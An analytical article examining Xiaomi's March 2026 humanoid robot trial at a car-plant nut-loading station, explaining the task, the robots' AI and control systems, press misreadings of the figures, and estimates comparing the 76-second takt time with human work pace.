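# Xiaomi's March 2026 humanoid robot trial compared with human pace and reliability on a car line

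## What did Xiaomi's robots do in the March 2026 trial?

In March 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi reported that two humanoid robots had worked autonomously for three hours at one station of its electric-car plant in Beijing. They picked up self-tapping nuts, which cut their own thread as a machine drives them in, and placed them where the station could tighten them. In 90.2% of attempts, the nuts on both sides of the station ended up correctly in place. The robots kept to the line's fastest pace of one unit every 76 seconds.

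Xiaomi, best known for smartphones, launched its first car, the SU7 sedan, in 2024. It had also shown a humanoid robot, CyberOne, before the trial, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Its Beijing plant already used ordinary industrial robots, which are mostly arms bolted to the floor, each set up for a single job. In a live broadcast on 10 February, Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, Lei Jun, said the plant had 600 to 700 of them and described assembly and inspection as completely automated, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). That was probably an overstatement. When Xiaomi published newer results from the nut station in July, it compared them with the pass rate of human workers, according to 凤凰网科技's *雷军谈小米机器人汽车工厂“实习* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. Presumably, then, people had been loading nuts by hand, and the humanoids were trying out their job.

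### The announcement

Lei announced the trial on 2 March in an article on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app. Zhang and Xing (2026) translated parts of it in *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories*. Lei wrote that the robots had begun to work autonomously at the nut-loading station and in handling material boxes. He added that the mean time between failures (the average working time between one failure and the next) and the success rate on single tasks were "steadily improving", a claim that is hard to assess without figures.

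Xiaomi's robotics engineers published the three-hour, 90.2% and 76-second figures in a technical post, available in condensed English as Xiaomi Tech's *How Xiaomi’s Tactile‑Enabled Robot Graduates from Lab to Automotive Assembly Line*. Internet Info Agency (2026) credited the same figures to Lei on the morning of 3 March, and Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Assembly Line* traces the story to a company statement on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. Whichever account came first, the figures were public before Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, discussed the trial with the American business broadcaster CNBC. Arjun Kharpal interviewed him on 4 March at the Mobile World Congress, the phone industry's trade show in Barcelona, according to Speak's *Xiaomi Trials Humanoid Robots in EV Factory*. Much of the English-language coverage follows that interview and not the technical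 post, which explains much of the confusion described below.

All of these statements come from Xiaomi. News reports reword them, occasionally introducing errors, but provide no independent count of nuts.

Lei was fairly careful about what the trial meant, writing that one success in a laboratory may take 10,000 failures, whereas a factory needs 10,000 tasks in a row to go right. He described the pace of production as the chasm between the two and conceded that the robots might still look "clumsy". He also predicted that large numbers of humanoids would work in Xiaomi's factories within five years. TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026) describes this forecast as a plan to deploy them, but Zhang and Xing translate Lei's words as "I predict", which is a weaker commitment than a plan.

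### The job, step by step

The station is in the plant's die-casting workshop, according to Supercar Blondie's *Xiaomi's humanoid robot has just completed complex EV assembly task*. Die casting means forcing molten metal into a mould. Car makers now use very large moulds to make a whole section of the body as one piece, which they once welded together from many smaller parts. Xiaomi's engineers call this integrated casting, and the nuts in the trial are for the floor panel made this way. Workers fit seats, trim and wheels later, in the plant's separate general assembly workshop.

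In each round, the robot grasps a loose nut from an automatic feeder and carries it to a positioning fixture, a frame that holds parts exactly where a machine needs them. A magnetic locating pin on the fixture keeps the nut in position. Ridges inside the nut, called splines, must line up with the pin before the nut can drop fully into place. This alignment is the delicate step because the nut sits at a different angle in the robot's grip each time.

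A slide table, a platform that runs along a straight track, then takes over from the robots. Xiaomi Tech mentions the table without describing its movement, but such tables usually carry a loaded fixture to the tool. The station then automatically tightens the nuts into the floor panel, and the robots go back to the feeder.

Xiaomi's video shows the two robots on opposite sides of the line, so each seems to have handled one side of the work. The 90.2% success rate counts only attempts in which both sides were done correctly. ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* reproduces an image from the trial with a separate display of performance data for each robot.

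The robots worked standing at a post and did not walk about, according to 辛 (2026) in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单*, which looks back at the March work from July. Balance still mattered because a two-legged machine has to keep itself upright as it leans and reaches, and Xiaomi built a good part of its control software around that. The trial therefore provides evidence about hands and timing at one fixed spot, but little about whether the same robots could fetch a box from across the hall.

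It is also not entirely clear which model of robot Xiaomi used. Weber (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Assemble Electric Vehicles in China*, identifies the two robots as CyberOne machines. Robotics and Automation News says only that Xiaomi appears to be using related technology.

### Nuts, not screws

Xiaomi's robots loaded nuts. They did not tighten the nuts or drive screws, though English-language press coverage could easily have given readers a different impression.

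The clearest mistake is in World Trade Scanner's *Xiaomi Tests Self-Developed Humanoid Robots in Car Production at Barcelona Mobile Congress*, which reports that the robots "picked and tightened screw nuts on car floors". The robots picked up the nuts, but the station tightened them. Wilkins, in *Xiaomi Now Using Humanoid Robots to Assemble Electric Cars*, describes the robots in the company's video as "gingerly applying lugnuts to a vehicle chassis", but lug nuts hold the wheels on, and wheels are fitted in another workshop. Other outlets described the job correctly only in the body of the article. Robotics and Automation News opens with a "repetitive fastening task" and explains some paragraphs later that the station did the fastening. Weber's headline has humanoids assembling electric vehicles, while the text describes them setting nuts on a fixture.

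In the trial, "installation" covers only the robot's share of the work, which ends with the nut seated on its pin. The word can mislead, because in ordinary English a nut is installed once it is tight. Xiaomi's technical post gives a success rate for "installation", and ChinaEVHome, working from the official data, describes a workflow that runs from grasping the nuts to installing them.

The station's Chinese name, 自攻螺母上件工站, is less ambiguous, because 上件 means putting a part on, as when loading a machine. Xiaomi also used the word "loading" in a later English filing with the Hong Kong stock exchange, which refers to a "self-tapping threaded insert nut loading station". The term "threaded insert" suggests that the part is a sleeve that stays in the surrounding metal and provides a thread for a bolt fitted later. This would make sense in a cast floor to which other components must be attached.

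At Xiaomi's station, a tool tightened the fasteners, turning each with a set force and stopping at the right moment, as factory tools have done for decades. The robots' success rate therefore doesn't measure whether a humanoid can handle a power screwdriver or judge when a joint is tight. The robots had to pick up a small part, which never lies in the hand the same way twice, and fit it over a magnetic pin. People do this sort of thing without thinking, but machines with fixed movements do it badly. The trial tested only this skill and should be judged on it alone.

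A second confusion concerns how much the robots did in their three hours. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot ‘Interns’ Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) has them "installing nuts and moving materials" during the shift. Xiaomi Tech ties the three hours and the 90.2% to the nut station only. Box handling was a separate pilot, and so was a station where a robot was to fit the badge on the front of the car; the March announcement gave no success rate for either. (The box station suffered in translation as well. Robotics and Automation News lists it as a "toilet bin handling workstation", where ChinaEVHome has the more likely "tote".)

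### "Interns" who did "90% of the work"

Lu told CNBC that the robots "weren't doing an official job, more like the interns". The comparison had been in use for two days. Lei had written of "internships" in his WeChat article, and *Xiaomi's humanoid robots start 'internship' at auto plant* (Ma, 2026) had appeared in China Daily on 3 March. Xiaomi was still using the comparison in July, when it discussed how far the robots were from being made permanent.

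By calling the robots interns, Lu lowered expectations and conceded that the plant did not depend on them. TechRepublic added that interns work under supervision, with someone at hand to correct their mistakes. That is a fair description of interns, but it is harder to tell whether the robots were supervised this way during those three hours, because Lu did not describe who stood next to them or what those people did.

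Lu's other remark was repeated more widely. Stock Alarm's *Xiaomi trials humanoid robots in its EV factory* carries the opening of CNBC's article, in which Lu says that two humanoid robots "can complete 90% of the work in three hours". CNBC was paraphrasing Lu, so it may have introduced the ambiguity. The phrase could mean nine tenths of what a human crew would get done, or nine tenths of the jobs on some list for the shift. TechRepublic chose roughly the second reading. Wilkins restored the decimal and wrote of "90.2 percent of the work", which looks more exact but is no clearer.

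The figure in Xiaomi's technical post is narrower than all of these. It is the share of attempts at one task, at one station, that ended with the nuts on both sides correctly in place. The March figures do not show how much of a human worker's job that amounts to.

### The vocabulary of a moving line

Several of the misreadings come from production terms that sound alike. The terms are easier to tell apart on a simple line, such as one in a hospital kitchen where meal trays move along a belt and a worker adds a cup and a bread roll to each.

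Takt time is the interval at which the line must finish one unit to meet its planned output. If a hospital kitchen has to send out 180 trays in an hour, its takt time is 20 seconds. That figure depends on the number of patients and the time available, so it stays the same however fast the staff work.

A station's cycle time runs from when it starts on one unit until it is ready for the next. Suppose the worker needs 12 seconds to place the cup and the roll, then waits 4 seconds while the full tray moves off and an empty one arrives. The cycle time is 16 seconds, and the task time, which counts only the handwork, is 12 seconds.

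The 76 seconds in Xiaomi's announcement is a takt time. Lei wrote of "production takt", and Xiaomi Tech of the fastest cadence of the line. Lu explained it to CNBC as the interval at which new cars leave the assembly line. Most English-language reports call it a cycle time, however, which invites misreading. Wilkins took the 76 seconds as the time the robots needed, found it "pretty slow going" and supposed that two humans would be faster. They may well be, but the interval between cars can't be used to work out how fast the robots moved. Xiaomi's headline figures include neither a cycle time nor a task time for the robots.

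First-pass yield is the share of units that leave a station correct without a retry or a repair. Xiaomi's both-sides success rate looks similar and may be the same measure, depending on whether Xiaomi counted a nut that went on at the second try as a success.

An intervention is any occasion on which a person helps, corrects or restarts a robot. World Trade Scanner wrote that Xiaomi's robots completed their tasks "without human intervention". Xiaomi Tech claimed that the robot ran autonomously for three hours, which is a weaker claim because a robot can choose all its own movements and still need somebody to pull a jammed nut off a pin before the next round. At the time, TechRepublic listed how often operators had to step in among the things Xiaomi had not made public.

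## Why is placing a nut hard for a humanoid robot?

A person doing this job can feel the nut catch on the pin, turn it slightly and let it drop, mostly without looking. The robot has to do the same with a hand that feels far less. It must also determine how it is holding each nut before it can correct the angle.

How far the hand has to turn a nut to fit it on its pin depends on the nut's splines, the ridges inside it. A nut with 12 evenly spaced ridges (an invented number) would fit in 12 positions, 30 degrees apart, so the hand would never have to turn it more than 15 degrees. Even that small turn is hard to get right, because the fingertips can't touch the ridges and the hand probably hides much of the nut from the cameras as it lowers the nut over the pin.

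The pin's magnetism also makes placement harder, because it pulls on the nut before the nut is in place, and the pull grows as the gap closes. The nut is therefore most likely to twist or slide in the robot's fingers during the last few millimetres, when the robot has the least time to correct it.

Xiaomi Tech lists the typical failures but gives no count for each. The nut jams before it is fully down when the splines don't line up with the pin. It can also fit the pin loosely, or the robot can miss the placement. A missed placement should be easy to spot because the pin is still empty. A loose fit is probably the hardest to detect, since the nut is roughly in place and may look right from above.

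The robots could correct at least some poor first contacts. In Xiaomi's pictures of successful placements, reproduced by ChinaEVHome, some nuts went straight on, while others first needed one or two adjustments, such as a turn or a sideways shift.

### From camera image to movement

TechNode reported that Lei named Xiaomi-Robotics-0 as the basis of the factory work. It is a vision-language-action model, an AI model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Xiaomi had released it openly in February, a month before the announcement.

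*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 4.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. Its first part, an existing vision-language model called Qwen3-VL, processes the images and the instruction. The second part, another network, uses that output and the current positions of the robot's joints to generate the movement.

The second network uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in five steps until they form a usable sequence of movements, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. In the real-robot tests, each sequence held 30 actions, enough for one second of motion. The calculation takes 80 milliseconds on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. That is less than the roughly 200 milliseconds a person needs to react to something they see, but it doesn't include the time the motors need to respond.

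Even so, a robot that stops for 80 milliseconds after every sequence moves in jerks. Cai and colleagues therefore let the robot continue the old sequence while the model computes the next one, which has to begin with the movements already under way. This makes the motion smoother, but because consecutive movements are usually alike, the model could do well in training by continuing the old movement and largely ignoring the images. To prevent this, they cut the link between the old movements and the later part of the new sequence, which then has to depend on the camera images.

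The tests used two six-joint robot arms with three cameras and no sense of touch. In one task, the arms took apart Lego structures and sorted the bricks by colour, with 5 to 34 bricks per trial. In the other, they folded towels in two half-hour runs for each method, and any towel that took more than two minutes counted as a failure. The finished model folded 1.2 towels a minute, against about 1 for the alternatives. A version without the fix sometimes gripped several layers of towel at once, then repeated the same flinging motion instead of letting go and grasping again. A robot could push at a jammed nut in the same way.

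The Lego results are less encouraging for factory use. Versions that paused to compute sorted slightly more of the bricks correctly than versions that kept moving. The versions that kept moving reacted more slowly, so their grips were less precise and some bricks shot out from between the fingers. The finished model still sorted the most bricks per minute. Fitting a nut over a spline is more like handling Lego than towels, and a car line needs both speed and correct placement, so the nut-loading robots presumably faced the same trade-off.

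### Adding practice to demonstrations

Engineers usually teach such a model by demonstration. An operator steers the robot by remote control, and the model learns to imitate the recordings. This takes many hours, and the operator's skill limits the result. With reinforcement learning, the robot also attempts the task itself and receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring movements more likely. According to Xiaomi Tech, combining demonstration with reinforcement learning reduced the need for remote-control recordings at the factory. The post refers readers to an earlier paper for technical details.

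*Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with just 20 demonstrations per task. The robot then practised each task about 100 times while a person watched, ready to correct it with a SpaceMouse, a three-dimensional joystick. A simple program turned each correction of more than a millimetre into a phrase such as "move right and forward". A second, smaller network learned from these pairs of corrections and phrases how to adjust the robot's movements when it received a phrase. The score was 1 for success and 0 for anything else.

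The tests used bolts, so they are the closest published comparison to placing a nut. A single arm with seven joints and a simple gripper had to stand a bolt upright, pick it up and fit it into a partly hidden slot, with five seconds for each task. After 101 minutes of practice, the arm succeeded in all 25 trials of each task. A method that only imitated human corrections had an average success rate of 25%.

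The 100% success rate may overstate the arm's reliability. An arm that failed one time in ten would still have about a 7% chance of completing 25 trials of one task without a mistake. Jin and colleagues also let an operator give correcting phrases during testing, so the arm may not have completed every trial unaided.

Longer runs failed more often. When the arm had to do all three steps in a row for each bolt, it succeeded in nine of ten runs with one bolt, six of ten with two or three bolts, and five of ten with four. A 50% success rate over 12 steps implies about 94% per step, if every step is equally likely to fail. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the decline to errors that build up during assembly, where the slot is partly out of view.

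The system Xiaomi used in the plant differs from this one. The bolt tests mainly used Octo, a model with about a seventeenth as many parameters as Xiaomi-Robotics-0. Xiaomi's diagram of the factory training, which ChinaEVHome reproduces, shows the same general scheme but with a larger network generating the movements. A second network, the critic, estimates how good each movement is. Training starts with recordings, then moves to live practice.

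### Telling whether the nut is seated

Practice only helps if each attempt is scored correctly, so the system has to detect whether the nut has been placed properly. Xiaomi Tech says the system does this by combining vision, touch and joint positions, and uses the result both to plan movements and to score them in training. The cameras are on the robot's head and wrist.

Each of the robot's sources of information can fail in a different way. Changing light or an obstructing hand can leave the cameras with little useful information. Touch works in the dark, but Xiaomi warns that unexpected contact with surrounding equipment can disturb it, according to Robotics & Automation News. Joint positions presumably help by giving the height of the hand. If it stops a few millimetres too high, the nut has probably jammed. If the robot wrongly judged a placement successful, it would leave a badly placed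 nut behind, and training would reward the movement that put it there. Xiaomi says combining these sources markedly reduced such errors, but gives no figure.

For touch, Xiaomi points to a system called TacRefineNet. *TacRefineNet* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-fingered hand with a grid of 11 by 9 pressure sensors, about 1.1 millimetres apart, on each fingertip. After the hand grasps an object, a network compares the pressure pattern with that of a correct grip and calculates how far the wrist should move. The hand then opens, shifts and grasps again, up to five times. Reading the sensors and computing the correction takes about a tenth of a second, not counting the movement itself.

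Wang and colleagues trained the network entirely in simulation, on 156,007 grasps of 15 plates, discs and rods, then tested it on a real hand with the objects clamped in place, ten times per object. The hand came within 10 degrees and 10 millimetres of a fixed target grip in 80.7% of trials, and of randomly chosen targets in 59.3%. For 5 degrees and 5 millimetres, the rates fell to 26% and 22%. Xiaomi Tech's *TacRefineNet*, a summary of the company's post about the system, describes the refinement as "millimetre-level", which overstates its precision. The average error after five corrections was about 5 millimetres and 3.5 degrees, which would be a poor result if the hand had to place a nut on a pin by touch alone.

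Discs did worst under the strict standard, at 10% with a fixed target. Rotating a disc barely changes the pressure on the fingertips, so the network gets little information about the disc's angle. A nut that is round on the outside would pose the same problem, and the splines that have to line up are on the inside. I therefore expect fingertip touch to be more useful for detecting a crooked grip, or when the nut meets the pin, than for finding the angle of the splines.

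Some independent evidence suggests that touch helps. In *TacZero*, Tanaka (2026) had a robot insert a cylindrical peg under the control of a general-purpose vision-language model with no special training for the task. The robot succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with touch and 10 of 20 without. A benefit from touch is plausible, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance, and the peg was smooth, so the test did not involve aligning splines.

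### Keeping a two-legged machine steady

All three of Xiaomi's published tests used arms, and none required a robot to stay on its feet, as the humanoids in the factory had to. According to Webull, a brokerage site that carries company news, the humanoid Xiaomi showed at the 2026 World Robot Conference has 66 joints, is 1.70 metres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, about as much as a person. Webull also reports that it had spent several months at the car plant.

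Xiaomi's whole-body controller turns an intended hand movement into joint commands. Xiaomi Tech describes four strictly ranked priorities: balance, safety, the task and then everything else. The controller uses quadratic programming, a standard method for finding the best compromise within fixed limits. It also uses null-space projection, which restricts each lower priority to movements that don't disturb the higher ones. If stretching an arm would tip the robot over, the controller can bend the hips to compensate, but if no compensation is possible, the hand stops before reaching its target.

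The controller computes each solution in less than a millisecond, so it can correct the robot's posture dozens of times while Xiaomi-Robotics-0 computes a single sequence of movements. This speed matters because the robot can start to fall before the next camera image arrives.

Xiaomi combines this with a second controller that learned to keep the robot balanced through reinforcement learning in simulation. Xiaomi Tech reports billions of simulated disturbances and failures, while Robotics & Automation News reports millions. Xiaomi then used the controller on the real robot without further training.

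Placing the nut ranks third, so when accuracy and balance conflict, the robot favors balance. An arm bolted to the floor doesn't have this conflict because it doesn't have to balance.

Xiaomi says the system at the nut-loading station uses the vision-language-action model, reinforcement learning, combined sensing and whole-body control. ChinaEVHome, reporting on the official data, also credits TacRefineNet. It is less clear whether the robots used TacRefineNet's full routine of opening the hand and grasping again, or only its sensors and training methods. Xiaomi published no factory test with one part switched off, so there is no way to tell how much each part contributed to the 90.2%.

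### Why not use an ordinary machine?

The humanoids handled the step between two machines, the feeder and the tightening tool, where a third machine would be the obvious choice.

Engineers have well-tried ways to place a nut with conventional machines. A vibrating feeder can deliver small parts facing the same way, and a gripper with a matching splined tip can hold a nut from the inside at a known angle, which removes much of the difficulty before the nut reaches the pin. A fixed arm can repeat a movement to within a fraction of a millimetre without legs or a model with billions of parameters. Xiaomi already runs hundreds of ordinary robots in the plant, so it has the expertise. A dedicated machine looks like the better choice for a factory that expects to fit the same nut to the same casting for years.

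A slight misalignment need not stop the line when an ordinary robot arm places a nut, because engineers have used springy wrists and force sensors for decades to help such arms with tight fits. A November 2026 article on 凤凰网科技 described ordinary arms as fragile, saying that if a part slips or jams, the system stops and waits for someone to reset it. But the article was about a different station that handles soft trim panels, which are less predictable than hard metal nuts, and it is openly favorable to Xiaomi.

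Xiaomi's main reply is that humanoids are more flexible. In a reply on Weibo on 5 November, Lei wrote that humanoid hardware can suit more jobs and settings without modification, according to the same article. A special gripper has to be scrapped when the nut changes, whereas a humanoid should need only new training. Webull quotes Xiang Diyun, who runs Xiaomi's robotics business, as saying that the company generally avoids work that industrial automation already covers. It looks for manual jobs with complicated procedures that conventional machines probably can't take over within one or two years.

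The nut-loading station doesn't fit that description well, because the robot repeats a single task there. The station makes more sense as a place to learn, and Xiaomi described it as a first step.

The value of a flexible robot also depends on how much work it takes to switch it to a new job. Cai and colleagues collected 338 hours of remote-control recordings for Lego and 400 for towels. Jin and colleagues needed far less, but when they moved their trained model from one robot to another, its success rate fell from 100% to zero. They attributed the drop to differences in hardware installation and background. Training on both robots together brought the rate back to nearly 100% after 47 minutes, so the problem was fixable but took extra work. Xiaomi's July successor model, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, is meant to reduce the amount of new data each job requires.

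The hardware has also changed. In October Xiaomi showed a new hand with 21 independent movements, designed around the work of people on its assembly line. The hand in the TacRefineNet tests had 11. Improving a hand during development is normal, but it suggests that the goal of one unchanged machine for many jobs has not yet been reached.

Two arms on a fixed stand, with the same hands, cameras and software, would be an option between the humanoid and the dedicated machine. Xiaomi's researchers used roughly this kind of equipment for their published tests. It could switch between many jobs through retraining, without having to sacrifice accuracy to stay upright. Legs are justified when a robot has to walk between stations or work in spaces built for people, but the March job required no walking.

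## Does a 76-second cycle match human pace?

Xiaomi's robots kept up with the line, but that doesn't mean they worked as fast as people. A trained worker would probably need three or four seconds to pick up one of these nuts and seat it. If each robot placed only one nut per car, it could have taken almost twenty times as long as a person and still met the 76-second requirement. The possible gap shrinks quickly with more nuts per car, but Xiaomi hasn't published how many there were.

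### Where the 76 seconds come from

The 76-second figure is about two years older than the robot trial. In April 2024, Lei Jun said the factory could build 40 cars an hour, with a new SU7 leaving the line every 76 seconds, according to motors.mega.mu's *One car every 76 seconds* (2024). Nepori (2024) gave the same two numbers in *Inside Xiaomi's EV Factory* after visiting the plant. The line then used ordinary machines and human workers, so the 76 seconds can't be a measurement of the humanoids.

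Xiaomi later applied the same number to the nut-loading station. In its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*, the company wrote that the robots had met "the production line's fastest takt time of 76 seconds". Lu told CNBC that keeping up was the biggest challenge, and that "the two humanoid robots are able to keep up our pace", as TechRepublic quotes him. Both statements mean that the robots finished within the time the line allows for each car, but neither includes how much of that time they used.

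By using the line's "fastest" cycle, Xiaomi held the robots to the strictest version of the requirement, since a plant can slow its line when orders fall and give every station more time. The line itself may not have run at that speed during the three hours. Xiaomi calls the event a demonstration in its results announcement, and business was slack around then. Deliveries of the YU7, Xiaomi's SUV, fell from 37,869 in January to 20,196 in February, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The robots may have finished each round within 76 seconds and still had time before the next floor panel was due.

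"Meeting" a takt time can also mean either that every round fitted into 76 seconds or that the average round did and some ran over. The difference is large on a real line, because late rounds make the next station wait and early rounds don't make up the lost time.

### Does the plant really make a car every 76 seconds?

A line that finishes a car every 76 seconds makes about 47 cars an hour. Lei's other figure, 40 an hour, would mean one every 90 seconds. He may have rounded generously, but more likely 76 seconds is the pace while the line is moving and 40 cars is the average hourly output after stoppages. The line would then be moving about 84% of the time, which is believable for a car plant.

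The lower figure, 40 cars an hour, also fits the plant's original design. News18a puts the first phase's planned capacity at 150,000 cars a year, which would take 3,750 hours at that rate. That is 15 hours a day for 250 days, about what two eight-hour shifts provide after meal breaks. At 47 cars an hour, less than 13 hours a day would be enough.

Demand soon outgrew the plan. The plant moved to two shifts in June 2024, and its pace was around 1,000 cars a day, according to KrASIA's *China's Xiaomi takes on Tesla, armed with 1,000 EV factory robots*, an account of a 2025 visit first published in Nikkei Asia. A thousand cars at 76 seconds each take just over 21 hours, so each shift would need more than ten and a half hours of nonstop production. In June 2025, Lei gave a range of 20,000 to 30,000 cars a month, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Founder Lei Jun Credits Auto Business Success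 to Smart Factory*. The upper end requires those 21 hours every day of the month. A single line could perhaps do that in a very good month, but the lower end looks more like normal operation.

By the end of 2025, the 76-second cycle no longer described the whole site. Xiaomi delivered 145,115 cars in the fourth quarter, an average of one every 55 seconds. One line running day and night for all 92 days at 76 seconds a car would have made about 104,600. Leftover stock is unlikely to explain a gap of 40,000 cars. Most of the difference presumably came from the plant's second phase, where Xiaomi had planned to build another 150,000 cars a year, according to EVMagz.

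Lu's 76 seconds therefore makes sense as the fastest cycle time of one line. It is neither an average nor the output of the whole factory. Xiaomi used it as the requirement at the nut-loading station, so that station presumably serves one such line.

The same caution applies to other manufacturers' figures. Tesla has advertised that its Shanghai plant turns out a car in less than 40 seconds, but the plant has more than one assembly line, so each station has longer than that. Figures for individual lines are more useful. BMW has given a little under 70 seconds for its Mini plant in Oxford, and Ford just under a minute for its F-150 pickup line in Dearborn. These figures are some years old, and both companies adjust the pace to their orders, but about a minute per car is common in high-volume plants. Xiaomi's line is therefore a little slower than many others. A robot that took 70 seconds per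 cycle would keep up with Xiaomi's line but not Ford's, even if it placed nuts equally well on both.

### Two ways to misread the number

TechRepublic concluded from the 76-second takt time that the robots "had to move at human speed, or faster". That follows only if a human worker needs all 76 seconds, and the takt time doesn't show whether one does.

A finished car leaves the line every 76 seconds because each station has 76 seconds per car, whether it fits a windscreen or places a nut. Building a car takes much longer. If a car passed through 300 stations (an invented number) at 76 seconds each, it would take over six hours to build, and a finished car would still leave every 76 seconds. Other readers found the robots embarrassingly slow. RoboHorizon's *Xiaomi Robot Hits 90% Success Rate* argues that they will need to become much faster because the factory produces an entire car in the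 time they have for a single task. That comparison treats the interval between finished cars as the time it takes to build one.

*Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* (Parolari, 2026) correctly explains that the robot is trying to hold the pace of one station in a highly automated line, not building a car.

Xiaomi's conventional robots also used most of a slot for one job during the Nikkei Asia visit, fitting car doors in about a minute, according to KrASIA. In the body shop, eight robots share each workstation, four on each side of the car, according to motors.mega.mu. Making those arms twice as fast would bring little benefit if the next station still needed 70 seconds. The same applies to a humanoid that uses most of its slot, at least as long as nothing goes wrong.

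The nut-loading station also comes some way before final assembly. The visitors saw castings travel from the press to three-tiered shelves nearby, and self-driving vehicles carry components between the press and inspection, so the station may not have to match the pace of final assembly at every moment. Over a whole day, though, it still has to complete one floor panel for every car, which leaves 76 seconds for each if the line runs at full speed.

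### How long would a person need?

People could do the task faster than the robots, according to Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Join Xiaomi EV Line as 'Interns'*. The article gives no evidence, and Xiaomi has published no human time for the station. A rough estimate is still possible because industrial engineers have long had to predict how long manual jobs will take before anyone has done them.

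Their best-known tool is Methods-Time Measurement (MTM), which Harold Maynard, Gustave Stegemerten and John Schwab published in 1948. They filmed factory workers, divided the work into basic movements such as reaching and grasping, and drew up tables with a standard time for each. To predict the time for a new job, an engineer lists its movements and adds up their times, which are measured in units of a hundred-thousandth of an hour, or 0.036 seconds. The tables assume a trained worker at a pace they can keep up for a whole shift.

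The table below applies the most detailed version, MTM-1, to one nut. It is based on three guesses about Xiaomi's station: that the feeder is 50 centimetres from the pin, that the worker has to pick the nut out from among others, and that the splines fit closely without a hard push.

| Movement | MTM-1 units | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 50 cm to the feeder | 19.6 | 0.71 |
| Grasp one small nut from among others | 9.1 | 0.33 |
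| Shift the nut in the fingers | 5.6 | 0.20 |
| Move it 50 cm to the pin | 21.8 | 0.78 |
| Line up the splines and seat the nut | 25.3 | 0.91 |
| Let go | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| **Total** | **83.4** | **3.00** |

The tightness of the fit is the largest uncertainty. If the splines are so tight that the worker has to press hard, MTM-1 gives 52.1 units for lining up and seating the nut, and the total rises to just under four seconds. MTM-1 has no entry for a magnetic pin. The magnet could slow a person down by pulling the nut askew, or speed them up by drawing it down once the splines line up. Gloves, an awkward posture and a last look to check that the nut is down would each add a little time. A practised worker could save some trips to the feeder by picking up several nuts at once.

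Four seconds per nut is therefore a cautious working figure. The number of nuts the station needs for each floor panel is also unknown. Parolari writes that the robot had to place nuts at two positioning points, which could mean one nut on each side or two groups of pins. The following table shows how long a person would need on one side of the station at four seconds per nut, and the longest a robot could take per nut if it had the full 76 seconds.

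| Nuts per side | Person's time | Share of the slot | Robot's limit per nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 s | 5% | 76 s |
| 4 | 16 s | 21% | 19 s |
| 8 | 32 s | 42% | 9.5 s |
| 16 | 64 s | 84% | 4.8 s |

With one nut per side, meeting the takt time is almost no evidence of human speed. The robots would have had to be nearly as fast as a trained person to fit 16, a remarkable result for a humanoid in 2026. Xiaomi would probably have advertised that, so a small number seems more likely, but this is only an inference from the fact that it didn't.

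Unless the station has a second fixture, the robots had less than 76 seconds to load the nuts, because nobody can put a nut on the pins while the fixture is at the tightening tool. If the slide table and the tool need 30 seconds, for example, the robots would have 46 seconds to load the pins, though they could fetch the next nuts during the other 30. The robots would then be somewhat faster than the table suggests. The comparison wouldn't change much for one nut per side, since a person would still need about a tenth of those 46 seconds.

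Xiaomi's July update gave neither the number of nuts per panel nor the robots' average task time, the two figures that would settle the matter. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* lists cycle time and the number of parts handled among the missing details. In the November test, robots sorted console covers for eight hours at another station. Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, notes that Xiaomi gave no total for the parts they sorted, so their pace cannot be compared with a person's.

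### Do two robots replace two workers?

People evidently do this job too, but Xiaomi hasn't said how many normally work at the station. The estimated times suggest one, although having two robots on opposite sides might suggest two.

Suppose the station needs one nut on each side. Two workers would each be busy for only four seconds out of 76. One worker could place both nuts and walk around the fixture between them. MTM-1 allows about half a second per pace, so ten paces there and ten back would take 11 seconds. With the two nuts, the total is 19 seconds, a quarter of the slot. With four nuts on each side, the same worker would need 43 seconds. One person would run out of time at about nine nuts per side.

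This assumes that the worker can walk around the station. A safety fence or the slide table's track could prevent that, and Xiaomi would then need a worker on each side, even if each had little to do. It seems unlikely that the company would have accepted this for long. Its body shop had 20 employees alongside 381 robots in 2024, according to motors.mega.mu, so its engineers are clearly used to keeping staffing low. A more natural solution would be to have one worker handle the nuts on both sides and some other duties nearby.

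If the station works that way, the two humanoids together did one person's nut loading, and probably less than one person's whole job. Each may have been half as productive as a worker at best. That is a minor criticism of a first trial, but it matters for claims about replacing people, because a company that needs two robots for one post has to buy and maintain both.

It may need more than two to keep the post filled. The robots in the November test charged twice during their eight hours, after about three hours and again after about six, according to a post Maxam cites from note, a Japanese blogging platform. If the humanoids at the nut-loading station also last around three hours, a two-shift day would involve at least four or five charging breaks. A person or another robot would have to place the nuts during those breaks. Human workers need breaks too, but plants already have relief workers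 who can cover many different stations.

### What spare time is good for

Plant engineers try to reduce the unused seconds in a slot but rarely try to eliminate them, because a station with no spare time falls behind whenever a round takes slightly longer than usual.

Suppose a robot's times follow a bell curve with an average of 70 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds. About two thirds of its rounds will take between 65 and 75 seconds, and about 11.5% will take longer than 76. At 47 cars an hour, the station would run late about five times an hour. If the average were 60 seconds with the same spread, it would run late about once in 1,450 rounds, or roughly once in 31 hours of production. Xiaomi could truthfully report that either robot met the takt time on average, but only the second would be tolerable on a working line.

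Human times also vary, probably more than a fixed machine's. But a worker who needs 19 seconds can take twice as long as usual and still finish with half the slot left. That is enough time to drop a nut, fetch another and seat it without delaying the next station. A robot can also try again if it has time, but how often the March robots could do so depends on how many seconds they had left.

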